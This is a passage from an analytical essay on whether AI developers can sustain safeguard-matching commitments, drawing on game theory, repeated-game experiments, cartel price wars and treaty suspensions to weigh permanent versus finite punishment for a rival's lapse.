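All of this assumes that B is tempted to lapse while A complies. Several writers deny this for the race to build AI that far surpasses humans. A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the argument with a small model. If nobody builds such AI, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, catastrophe follows with probability q and is worth −D to everyone; otherwise the builder wins W at the other side's expense. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

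When the other side holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative if

q > W/(W + D).

Above this threshold, neither side wants to build if the other doesn't, but each still wants to build if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more, according to the post. Abraham and colleagues find the same division in their one-shot model, where the race is a prisoner's dilemma if Δ exceeds c and has two equilibria if it doesn't. The philosopher's case has precedents. Katja Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that AI is unlike an arms race and that developers can make commitments and observe whether others keep them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates of racing underestimate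 its risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

The post quotes two people who think otherwise. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable, because breaking out would be too easy and the reward too great. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, whereas a country that holds back from AI has nothing to retaliate with. On this view, an agreement needs a probability of doom well above 50%. The post replies that 50% is the threshold only if winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, and that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is. It concedes that verification is hard.

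One commenter pointed out that winning could be as good as doom is bad, and that an individual leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If W is that large, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma at quite high values of q. The author also accepts that if winning is better than losing is bad, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause when q is very low. The game is then Deadlock, and A's threat to relax has no deterrent effect.

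*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more each spends on speed, and beyond a certain number they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. But a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down as well, according to the University of Chicago's article on the study, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In the payoff table for A and B, by contrast, restraint by A alone would not change B's choice in a single quarter. If the firms' model is closer to the truth, A's unconditional safeguards induce some of the restraint in B that would otherwise require a threat.

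In a stag hunt, B isn't tempted to lapse, so A has nothing to deter and the length formula doesn't apply. A relaxes only because complying alone is bad for it, and it has no reason to continue once B complies again. A fixed phase can still be useful after an accident or a misunderstanding, when both sides want to return to compliance but neither wants to go first. A date that both know lets them return together, whereas grim trigger would keep them in the worse equilibrium permanently.

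The argument probably doesn't apply to every safeguard. A weak filter on a model that is good at hacking may lead to deaths and large financial losses, but its developer probably doesn't expect to die as a result, so it can still gain by lapsing. Limits on training the most powerful models fit a stag hunt better. Developers also disagree about q. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts q at 20% would expect to lose by building alone, while one that puts it at 5% would expect to gain half the value of winning. So A can believe that it is in a stag hunt and still face a rival that only punishment would stop.

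## Experiments with repeated games

The theory gives the shortest punishment that deters a rival who knows the rule, believes it will be followed and calculates correctly. Experiments show which rules people adopt when they play for money and, to some extent, how much those rules earn.

A laboratory can't run an endless game, so after each round a computer continues the game with a fixed probability that the players know. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. For players who care only about expected earnings, the probability of continuing serves as δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) report in their survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, that cooperation falls close to zero in the last round when players know which round is last, and that games with a random end show no such fall.

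### Patience beyond the minimum

In Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, 266 New York University undergraduates played the prisoner's dilemma on computers. Each played between 23 and 77 games, with a randomly drawn partner each time. A player earned 50 points for defecting alone, 25 if both defected and 12 for cooperating alone. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points, and the chance of another round after each one was 50% or 75%. A point was worth 0.6 cents, and subjects earned about $26 on average.

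The table gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a game, over the whole session, below two thresholds for δ.

| | Mutual cooperation pays 32 | Pays 40 | Pays 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim-trigger threshold | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Risk-based threshold | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| Cooperation at δ = 0.75 | 26% | 61% | 85% |

In two cases, δ lies between the thresholds (0.75 with a payoff of 32, and 0.5 with a payoff of 40). Cooperation was possible in equilibrium there, but most subjects defected, and first-round cooperation fell from 31% early in the sessions to 22% after about 110 rounds. In the three cases above both thresholds, it rose from 47% to 71%.

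The grim-trigger threshold assumes that B is sure A will comply until B lapses. If B is unsure, it also has to consider what it loses by complying alone. Call this loss s. In the payoff table for A and B it is 1, because B gets 0 where it could have had 1. The risk-based threshold, which economists call risk dominance, is the δ at which B would comply if it thought A equally likely to play grim trigger or to lapse forever:

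δ ≥ (g + s)/(g + s + ℓ).

For A and B, this threshold is (2 + 1)/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the grim-trigger threshold. At δ = 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 to B if A plays grim trigger and 1.5 if A always lapses, while lapsing is worth 6.5 and 2.5. If B thinks A is equally likely to play either strategy, both choices average 4.5, so B is indifferent.

The 2016 survey, which pools 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, finds the same pattern beyond a single university. By the seventh game, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round when δ was above the risk-based threshold, and 16% did when it was below. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the 39% in the table shows. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is worthwhile even for a player who thinks the other will probably defect.

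### A finite phase asks for more trust

The experiments bear on the choice between the rules because a finite punishment phase does worse than grim trigger against a rival that never complies. Under grim trigger, B complies alone once and then stops. Under a phase of k quarters, B restores its safeguards each time the phase ends, and loses s again each time. Repeating the calculation above for a phase gives

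g + s ≤ ℓ(δ + δ² + … + δ^k),

which is the earlier condition for deterrence with g + s in place of g. For A and B, it produces these figures:

| Length of punishment | δ needed to deter | δ needed at even odds | Chance of A complying that B must believe in, at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 0.62 | 0.82 | 41% |
| 3 quarters | 0.54 | 0.69 | 26% |
| 4 quarters | 0.52 | 0.64 | 19% |
| Permanent | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6% |

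In the earlier example, where the race had a 20% chance of ending each quarter, δ was 0.78. At that value, a two-quarter punishment phase deters a rival that trusts A, but the phase must last at least three quarters to make complying worth the risk for a rival that gives A even odds of complying. The last column shows that under grim trigger a developer needs very little confidence in its rival to start complying, because the strategy protects it from being exploited repeatedly. A phase that ends only if the rival has restored its own safeguards would give much of the same protection, but it would no longer end automatically on a set date.

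The last column matters only if players doubt each other. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked subjects what they expected the other player to do. The answers were accurate apart from some systematic errors, including pessimism early on. If developers are also too pessimistic at first, a short punishment phase is hardest to adopt when a safeguard-matching commitment is new.

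### Which punishments people choose

Researchers have two ways to find out how people punish. They can infer strategies from play, or they can ask for them.

The 2011 paper inferred subjects' strategies by assuming that each followed one of six, with occasional mistakes, and estimating the mix that best explained the later games. Always defecting accounted for an estimated 92% of subjects in the treatment least favourable to cooperation and none in the most favourable. Tit-for-tat rose from 8% to 56% between the same two treatments. Grim trigger reached 27% in one treatment, but none of its estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. One of the six strategies used a finite punishment phase, defecting for two rounds after any defection and then cooperating again. Its estimated share was 24% in the most favourable treatment and zero in the other five.

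Such estimates are shaky, since two players who always cooperate never reveal how they would have punished. *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2019), by Dal Bó and Fréchette, checked the method by also asking subjects for their strategies. When the game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round and mutual cooperation earned 48 points, the estimates from play were 56% for grim trigger and 13% for tit-for-tat. The strategies subjects specified were 41% grim trigger and 36% tit-for-tat.

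The 2019 study had three stages. Subjects first played normally for 20 minutes. They then wrote a plan and could revise it between games, while still choosing each move themselves. In the last stage, the plan played 15 games for them at the usual pay, so a careless plan cost money. In the first version of the experiment, with 246 subjects, a plan consisted of five answers: what to do in the first round, and what to do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The final plans included these three most often:

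| δ, and payoff for mutual cooperation | Permanent defection | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 32 points | 58% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5, 48 points | 32% | 13% | 36% |
| 0.75, 32 points | 41% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.75, 48 points | 9% | 33% | 39% |
| 0.9, 32 points | 14% | 42% | 12% |

Grim trigger was the most common strategy when mutual cooperation paid best. When cooperation paid less, longer games made people more cooperative, but they mostly adopted tit-for-tat instead.

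Answers to five questions about the last round can't capture a punishment lasting several rounds, so other sessions offered a menu of strategies. One option was a finite punishment phase, in which subjects entered the number of rounds to defect before going back to the start. Across all the menu sessions, including one set with δ = 0.95 and one with a wider range of options, 200 subjects submitted final plans. Converting the percentages to head counts gives 49 for permanent defection, 47 for grim trigger and 44 for tit-for-tat. Only five subjects chose the finite phase, and they set its length at 1, 2, 2, 10 and 12 rounds.

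In these experiments, people who wanted to return to cooperation almost never decided when to stop punishing by counting rounds. They let the other player's conduct end the punishment, as tit-for-tat does. That was easy because they saw the other player's move at once and could lose only a few cents by misjudging it. A developer that can't see a rival's internal safeguards has more reason to punish for a fixed period. The rarity of fixed punishment phases in the experiments shows that they don't occur to people or don't appeal to them, but not that they would work badly.

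People also seem to choose grim trigger less often when games last longer. With 32 points for mutual cooperation, its share in the menu sessions was 21% at δ = 0.9 and 6% at δ = 0.95, while the share of a version that waits for two consecutive bad rounds before giving up rose from 6% to 14%. With about 35 subjects in each group, the fall in grim trigger could be chance (p = 0.14), but Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found a similar pattern. They compared several ways of creating a repeated game in the laboratory, some of which shrink the payoffs from round to round as well as ending the game at random. At the same discount rate, subjects used grim trigger less and defected more when they expected longer interactions. People apparently respond differently to impatience and to the chance of an early end, although the two are interchangeable in theory.

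People also worry little about whether their threats are subgame perfect. At δ = 0.95, 72% of their plans would not form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if both players used the same one. Tit-for-tat is one of these plans, because a player facing it would often do better to ignore a defection than to punish it. Apparently a threat can persuade someone even if it isn't credible in this sense.

### When moves go wrong

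All of these subjects saw exactly what their partners had chosen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added mistakes in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). Their 384 subjects played at Harvard, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only the move their partner actually made, not the one their partner intended.

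Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. Thirty units were worth a dollar. With a benefit of 4, g and ℓ are both 2, as they are for A and B, but complying alone costs 2 rather than 1. When the benefit was 3, the only equilibrium was permanent defection, and subjects cooperated 32% of the time. When it was higher, they cooperated 49–61% of the time.

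Mistakes at this rate quickly end cooperation under grim trigger. At least one of the two moves goes wrong in 23% of rounds, so the first mistake comes after about four rounds on average, in games that last about eight. Subjects adapted to these mistakes. The figures below come from the treatments with a benefit of 8.

| | No mistakes | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
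| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using grim trigger | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| Estimated share using grim trigger after two or three bad rounds in a row | 16% | 9% | 16% |

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which is waiting before punishing, from forgiveness, which is ending a punishment once it has begun. The distinction matters for a commitment clause because A could demand repeated evidence of a lapse before relaxing its safeguards and still never restore them.

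Many subjects did something like that. In the treatment with a benefit of 4, the closest to A and B, an estimated 53% used some form of permanent punishment. Only 7% started it after a single defection, while 18% waited for two bad rounds in a row and 28% for three. When the benefit was 8, which gave subjects more to gain from returning to cooperation, an estimated 20% punished permanently and 57% used forgiving strategies (including always cooperating).

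The estimates probably overstate permanent punishment somewhat. The list of 20 candidate strategies had no fixed punishment longer than two rounds, so the method may have classified players who would have resumed cooperating after three or four rounds as grim. The list did include a strategy that punishes for two rounds and then automatically returns to cooperation, but its estimated share was never distinguishable from zero.

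Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, and many were also forgiving. At a benefit of 3, permanent defection earned the most. However, earnings depend on the other players' strategies, and lenient strategies can be exploited. Tit-for-two-tats, a popular strategy, punishes only after two defections in a row, so a player who defects every other round never triggers it and earns more than the others in a population of tit-for-two-tats players.

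Grim trigger that waits for two consecutive bad rounds is harder to exploit. A rival could safely defect once if mistakes never happened, but when they do, an accident in the round after a deliberate defection can end cooperation permanently. At a benefit of 8, this risk is enough to make the rule an equilibrium. A threat to relax safeguards permanently after two consecutive lapses could therefore deter even the first lapse, if accidents are common enough.

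The mistakes in this experiment differ from the false alarms in Green and Porter's cartel. When a move was reversed to defection, the partner did lose the benefit, much as attackers do get through a filter that fails by accident. In a false alarm, only the evidence is wrong. Aoyagi and Fréchette's 2009 experiment is closer to Green and Porter's case, because its subjects never saw each other's moves, only a shared noisy number that depended on both. The 2011 paper reports that cooperation increased with the quality of this signal. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, subjects who faced a noisy signal based their moves on the latest round alone, so they could not count out a punishment of several rounds.

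The main finding on noise looks solid. The replication atlas FORRT lists one attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, to repeat the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and records it as successful.

### Students and AI developers

These subjects were mostly students playing for about $25, and in the Harvard experiment they took 1.3 seconds per decision on average. A company's decision to drop its misuse filters would involve lawyers, engineers, a board and probably a government. It would be harder to reverse on a whim, so a company's plan to relax its safeguards permanently, or to reinstate them automatically, might be more believable than a student's plan.

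The motives of subjects in these experiments may carry over to AI firms better than the stakes do. The 2016 survey finds no robust evidence that altruism, risk aversion or training in economics affects cooperation where it can be an equilibrium. When researchers asked subjects for their reasons, most said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run. Firms plausibly reason the same way.

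Subjects in the laboratory also lose little by punishing permanently. At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, so a grim trigger runs for a few rounds before the subject meets somebody new. This may explain part of grim trigger's popularity, and it fits with the strategy's apparent decline in longer games. A developer that abandoned its safeguards for good, however, would face the same rivals for as long as the race lasted. Punishment in the laboratory also harms nobody outside the pair, so subjects have no reason to keep it short for the sake of bystanders.

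Most of the results above come from people who had already played many games, whereas δ has little effect on behaviour in a first game. For payoffs like Roth and Murnighan's, the survey predicts from its pooled data that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% adds 13 percentage points to cooperation in the first game and 61 in the fifteenth. AI developers will play this game once, so their first responses to a lapse may follow the incentives much less closely than the formulas assume. A clause that specifies k in advance would at least spare them from working it out during a crisis.

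The payoffs in these games stay the same from round to round, and nobody can win outright. According to its title, the AI race experiment described earlier found that falling behind drives unsafe development. If that is true of companies, a developer that loses ground during a punishment phase may not reinstate its safeguards on the agreed date.

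## The record of cartels and suspended treaties

Companies and governments have punished lapses when far more was at stake than the few dollars in a laboratory game, and some left records of how long the punishment lasted and whether cooperation returned. These records can't show which punishment deters best, because a threat that works perfectly is never carried out. In the cases below, either a threat failed or a false alarm set off the punishment. They show which punishments people chose and which agreements survived them.

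### Price wars on the railroads

In the early 1880s, a few railroads carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast under a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee, which was legal at the time. Its consultant, Albert Fink, announced an official rate and hired people to count the freight cars leaving Chicago. The members therefore knew how much grain each railroad carried, but not whether one had secretly charged less, as Ellison (2022) explains in an MIT lecture. Ships on the Great Lakes also carried grain whenever the lakes weren't frozen, so a railroad's traffic could rise or fall for reasons other than cheating.

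Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether these railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars, as in Green and Porter's theory. The data cover 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886. Changes in demand and costs alone could not explain the prices. Newspapers had reported when price wars were under way, but Porter doubted the reports and also estimated the war weeks from prices and quantities. The two counts, which Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, set side by side, look like this:

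| Year | Weeks in the data | Weeks of price war, Porter's estimate | Weeks of price war, press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 52 | 26 | 37 |
| 1882 | 52 | 11 | 4 |
| 1883 | 52 | 0 | 5 |
| 1884 | 52 | 19 | 30 |
| 1885 | 52 | 26 | 40 |
| 1886 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 328 | 82 | 125 |

The railroads spent at least a quarter of the time punishing each other with price wars. The average rate was about 28 cents per hundred pounds when they cooperated and about 16 cents during a war. In one war the rate fell to 12 cents, at which Ellison thinks the railroads were losing money, and then jumped back up.

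There were between 8 and 11 wars. Dividing Porter's 82 weeks among them gives an average length of seven to ten weeks. Ellison's estimates give a war about a 7% chance of ending in any week, which implies an average of about 14 weeks. A typical war therefore lasted two to three and a half months, roughly one period in the examples used for A and B. By Porter's estimate, the railroads went back to the official rate after every war. The estimates don't show whether Fink fixed the length of a war in advance. With so few wars, a ten-week rule would be hard to distinguish from a habit of stopping when it seemed safe.

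The cause of the wars is less clear. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's theory. A war was somewhat more likely to start after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after a surprise in total demand. (The slides for the lecture, *Dynamic Competition* (2022), give unexpectedly low demand as the trigger, which fits the theory, but in the lecture itself Ellison says unexpectedly high.) Both effects were weak. A railroad that cheated might have gained 10% in market share while raising the chance of a war by only a few percent, so cheating would have been profitable. Perhaps Fink was too slow to punish, or the real trigger was something Ellison's variables don't capture. Ellison also found signs that some railroads secretly cut prices.

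Mariuzzo and Walsh traced the price wars to unexpected shocks in New York grain prices, and found no such role for unusual movements in individual railroads' market shares. If they are right, most of the wars began with something very close to a false alarm, a price shock that no member had caused. The cartel would then have survived many false alarms, which it could do only because its punishments ended.

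Not everybody would call that survival. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) point out in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that researchers struggle to tell a price war that enforces a cartel from one that marks its collapse. They list a Midwestern railroad cartel dating from 1879, almost certainly this one, as three separate cartels that lasted 1.7 years each on average. The label matters less for safeguards than for economic theory, because the public cares whether the filters come back and would not mind if the developers called the result a new agreement.

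### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners punished each other much more mildly. In December 1927, fourteen firms that refined nearly all the country's cane sugar founded the Sugar Institute, which operated until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. The Institute banned quantity discounts, long-term contracts and many other special terms, because a firm could hide a price cut in any of them, but it didn't fix prices. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on more than 500 pages of private notes that Louis Placé, an executive at one refiner, took on the Institute's meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930.

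The arrangement made money. The margin between raw and refined sugar was 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds higher than in the three previous years. The markup over cost reached about three-quarters of its level in 1892, when one company had 92% of the market.

The refiners did cheat. One overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for favoured customers. Another knowingly sold to a dummy company that fronted for a broker the Institute had ruled out. When the Institute uncovered a single incident, the refiner typically confessed, offered an excuse or blamed a broker, and then stopped, and the others did not retaliate. If a refiner cheated for longer or did so openly, the others matched it. When one refiner lowered its rail freight charge to the cheaper barge rate, its rivals did the same. They didn't also cut the price of sugar, although in theory punishing the refiner by every available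 means should have deterred more cheating.

The refiners usually discussed an accusation before anyone retaliated. An accuser needed evidence that would persuade the others, because a firm that retaliated alone might look like a cheat itself. This process caught several false alarms. In one case, the Institute's investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show a refiner, Godchaux, selling to a banned broker. Placé examined it after the meeting and decided that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the Institute told the members about the mistake. In another, the investigator had reported a concession on one barrel of caked sugar as a concession on a much larger amount of powdered sugar. When Godchaux retaliated against a rival by withholding its statistics, the other refiners objected that it should have acted openly.

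Genesove and Mullin see the refiners as accepting some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's cartel accept that they will sometimes punish the innocent so that nobody cheats. The refiners' approach depended on weekly meetings at which rivals judged each other's conduct, and AI developers could not hold such meetings without antitrust risk.

The refiners reserved harsher punishment for large-scale cheating, which happened only in the South, at the edge of the market. By June 1929 an investigator described the code of conduct as dead in Texas, and the Californian refiner C&H threatened to ask for the code's complete suspension there. Elsewhere in the South, the Institute let members match the prices of a Cuban competitor, Hershey, if they named it and announced the exact territory. This relaxation was limited by territory rather than time. A developer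 could similarly relax a safeguard only for the product or market in which its rival had lapsed.

This restraint was partly organisational. Refiners sold through brokers who earned a commission on each sale and so had every reason to offer secret discounts. A refiner could not easily tell its brokers to ignore the rules one day and obey them again the next. A developer's sales staff might find such a reversal just as hard, since on the reinstatement date they would have to tell customers that the model would no longer answer requests it had answered for a year.

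Frequent meetings might also have let offenders talk their way out of punishment, the danger Farrell and Maskin describe in their argument about renegotiation. Genesove and Mullin found no case in Placé's notes in which a refiner retracted a threat or bargained its way out of a punishment. But the notes cover only eighteen months, and the punishments were mild enough that offenders had little to bargain over.

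### Other ways cartels keep order

The sugar refiners were probably more typical than the railroads. Levenstein and Suslow conclude from a wide range of studies that successful cartels invest in monitoring rather than rely on price wars, which are expensive for everybody. Some also require the offender to compensate other members. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from a member that had sold less. This resembles the penance that game theorists proposed as an alternative to grim trigger. If AI developers could agree on something like it, they could punish a lapse without relaxing any safeguards.

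Explicit threats can also help to sustain cooperation, as Levenstein found in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, a study of the bromine cartel's records from 1885 to 1914. The survey lists four separate bromine cartels, which lasted between three and ten years each, and eight potash cartels. Cooperation often returns after a collapse, and in some industries it lasts longer each time as the firms learn from their failures. Swedish brewers formed a cartel in 1894 after a decade of largely unsuccessful negotiations, and a more successful one in 1906 that lasted fifty years.

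This is encouraging evidence that cooperation can survive a punishment, but the sample is strongly biased. Prosecutors chose many of the cartels in these studies, and historians chose others for their interesting histories or good records. Cartels that collapsed once and never re-formed attract less attention. New competitors and disagreements over how to adjust the deal also destroyed cartels more often than cheating did.

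Igami and Sugaya (2022), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, estimated whether members of the 1990s vitamin cartels had more to gain from colluding or from breaking away. Breaking away was probably more profitable for vitamin C producers by the time their cartel collapsed in 1995. For vitamins A and E and beta carotene, colluding was clearly more profitable until prosecutors intervened in 1999. The vitamin C cartel faced both new entrants and falling demand, and might have survived either one alone, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*. Both changes reduce what a member loses when cooperation ends, and a new entrant with no safeguards could have the same effect on an agreement between two AI developers.

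### Countermeasures between states

International law has rules for a very similar situation. When one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may stop performing some of its own obligations in return, which lawyers call a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of experts, set out the conditions for this in Articles 49 to 53 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty and don't apply to companies, but courts and governments often rely on them.

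| Article | Rule for states | The same rule applied to A |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | The only permitted aim is to make the offender comply. The state suspends obligations that it owes to the offender, for the time being, and as far as possible in a way that lets it resume them. | A relaxes only what it can restore. |
| 50 | The ban on force, fundamental human rights and certain other obligations stay in place whatever the offender did. | Some safeguards are out of bounds. |
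| 51 | The response must be commensurate with the injury. | A small lapse by B does not justify dropping everything. |
| 52 | The state must first call on the offender to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to preserve its rights. | A publishes its accusation before it relaxes. |
| 53 | The countermeasure ends as soon as the offender has met its obligations. | The end date depends on B. |

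These rules exclude grim trigger, since a countermeasure that can never end can't induce compliance. A state's countermeasure lasts exactly as long as the breach and its consequences do, so the rules don't prescribe a finite punishment phase of set length either.

A punishment that stops as soon as B behaves is usually too weak, since one quarter of relaxation never cancels B's gain from a one-quarter lapse when g = ℓ. The law makes up for this by requiring an offender to make full reparation for the injury as well as stop the breach. While B lapsed alone, A earned 0 instead of 3. If B had to pay A that 3 a quarter later, the payment would be worth 2.7 today at δ = 0.9, more than the 2 that B gained. B would also prefer to pay, because paying and then complying is worth 27 to it, while refusing and facing mutual relaxation forever is worth 10. With reparation, A could therefore deter B without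 any minimum length of punishment. AI developers currently have no comparable way to make a rival pay for a lapse.

The International Court of Justice has applied the rule on proportionality. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, and Hungary later abandoned its part. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting 80 to 90% of the river's water on its own territory. In 1997, the court held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because it was out of proportion to the injury.

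In its commentary on the articles, the Commission also explains that a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment is responsible for the resulting breach if that assessment is wrong. In the example where A gained from a false accusation, a similar rule would have removed much of the gain.

A countermeasure may suspend only obligations that the punishing state owes to the offender, and this limit is the hardest part to apply to AI safeguards. Most AI safeguards are not owed to a rival. A's misuse filters protect people who might die in an attack, and those people had no part in B's lapse. By this logic, A could stop sharing security research with B, but could not drop its filters in response to B dropping its own.

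### Suspending or ending a treaty

The law of treaties is more permissive. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty lets the other party suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The injured state may therefore choose something like grim trigger, but it must normally give three months' notice. If it suspends the treaty instead, Article 72 requires both sides to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. For A and B, such a rule would forbid publishing model weights during a punishment phase, because publication can't be reversed.

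Article 60 contains two rules for treaties with many parties that support opposite conclusions when applied to AI. The first lets any innocent party suspend its own performance if the treaty is one where a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, and an agreement among rival developers not to race fits the rule well. The second forbids suspending provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so an army may not mistreat its prisoners even if the enemy does.

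A limit on how fast developers train stronger models resembles disarmament, since a company that keeps it alone may fall dangerously behind. A filter that stops a novice from getting help with a biological weapon is more like the humanitarian rules, because it protects outsiders and remains useful, though less so, when a rival's filter is bad. A commitment could make only safeguards of the first kind conditional on rivals keeping them too.

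### Trade retaliation

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules make punishment temporary. If a member loses a dispute and doesn't change its policy within a reasonable period, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Under Article 22 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, and arbitrators decide the amount if the parties disagree. The retaliation must stop once the offending policy is removed or the two sides settle.

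Temporary punishments can last a long time. The United States imposed tariffs on European goods in April 1999 over the European Union's rules on banana imports, and lifted them in July 2001 after a settlement. In July 1999 it imposed further tariffs over the Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. Those lasted almost twelve years, until May 2011. The Union kept the ban but agreed to import more hormone-free beef. A punishment tied to the offender's compliance can therefore outlast any punishment phase that a developer would plausibly write into a commitment, and may end through a bargain that leaves part of the original lapse in place.

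The procedure is also slow. In both disputes, about three years passed between the creation of the panel that heard the case and the first tariffs, and the WTO doesn't normally make a loser pay for harm done in the meantime. If A took twelve quarters to respond to B, even permanent punishment would deter B only if δ were at least 0.944 (with g = ℓ). Governments still comply with most rulings against them, so something other than the discounted cost of tariffs must motivate them, probably including their interest in keeping the system working. But that interest has limits. The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can now stall a case by appealing.

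### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

Arms control has a worse record. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire such missiles.

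For more than four years the United States complained of Russian violations but kept to the INF Treaty. In December 2018 it gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal. Russia responded by suspending its own participation. Neither side changed course, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

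Russia then offered not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first, which closely resembles a safeguard-matching commitment. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the missile at the centre of the dispute. The United States sent a launcher for medium-range missiles to the Philippines in April 2024, and that July it announced plans to station long-range missiles in Germany from 2026. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025, it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium.

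Two other agreements with Russia followed the same pattern. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, and four years later the United States and its allies stopped sharing data under it with Russia but kept sharing with everybody else. Russia suspended New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding data and inspections, which it described as lawful and reversible countermeasures, but said it would respect the limits on warheads as long as Russia did. The table compares these responses with the trade cases.

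| Response to an alleged lapse | Dates | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs over banana imports | 1999–2001 | Settlement |
| Tariffs over hormone-treated beef | 1999–2011 | Settlement, with the ban still in place |
| Withholding data from Russia under the conventional forces treaty | 2011–2023 | Russia withdrew from the treaty |
| Suspension of the intermediate-range missile treaty | February–August 2019 | The United States withdrew |
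| Withholding data and inspections under New START | 2023–2026 | The treaty expired |

In none of the three arms-control cases did the suspended obligations return. This doesn't prove that suspension ends agreements, because relations between Russia and the West were collapsing for other reasons, above all the war in Ukraine, and three treaties with the same country are closer to one case than to three. The trade disputes also had two advantages over the arms disputes. An outside panel had decided who was at fault, and a government can cancel a tariff overnight, whereas a new missile system creates budgets, bases and suspicions that remain after a change of policy. Relaxing AI safeguards such as filters is closer to imposing a tariff, because it is easy to reverse, while relaxing limits on training is closer to building missiles.

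The missile treaty may also not have been a prisoner's dilemma by 2019. China, which the treaty didn't bind, had built up a large force of intermediate-range missiles, and American officials gave this as a reason to leave. Russian leaders had complained since at least 2007 that the treaty no longer served their interests. If both sides preferred to have no treaty, the threat to end it could not have deterred Russia, and Russia's violation gave the United States a reason to do what it partly wanted to do anyway. A rival's lapse would similarly give an AI developer that regretted its safeguards a reason to drop them.

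The form of the suspension also mattered. The notice of February 2019 set a date on which the treaty would end unless Russia acted, and Russia did nothing that satisfied the United States, so the treaty ended. After a finite punishment phase, the obligations return by default, and a government or company that wants to abandon them for good has to say so and defend the decision. Automatic return probably would not have saved this treaty, given what both sides wanted, but it would have forced the United States to decide in August 2019 whether it was punishing Russia or leaving.

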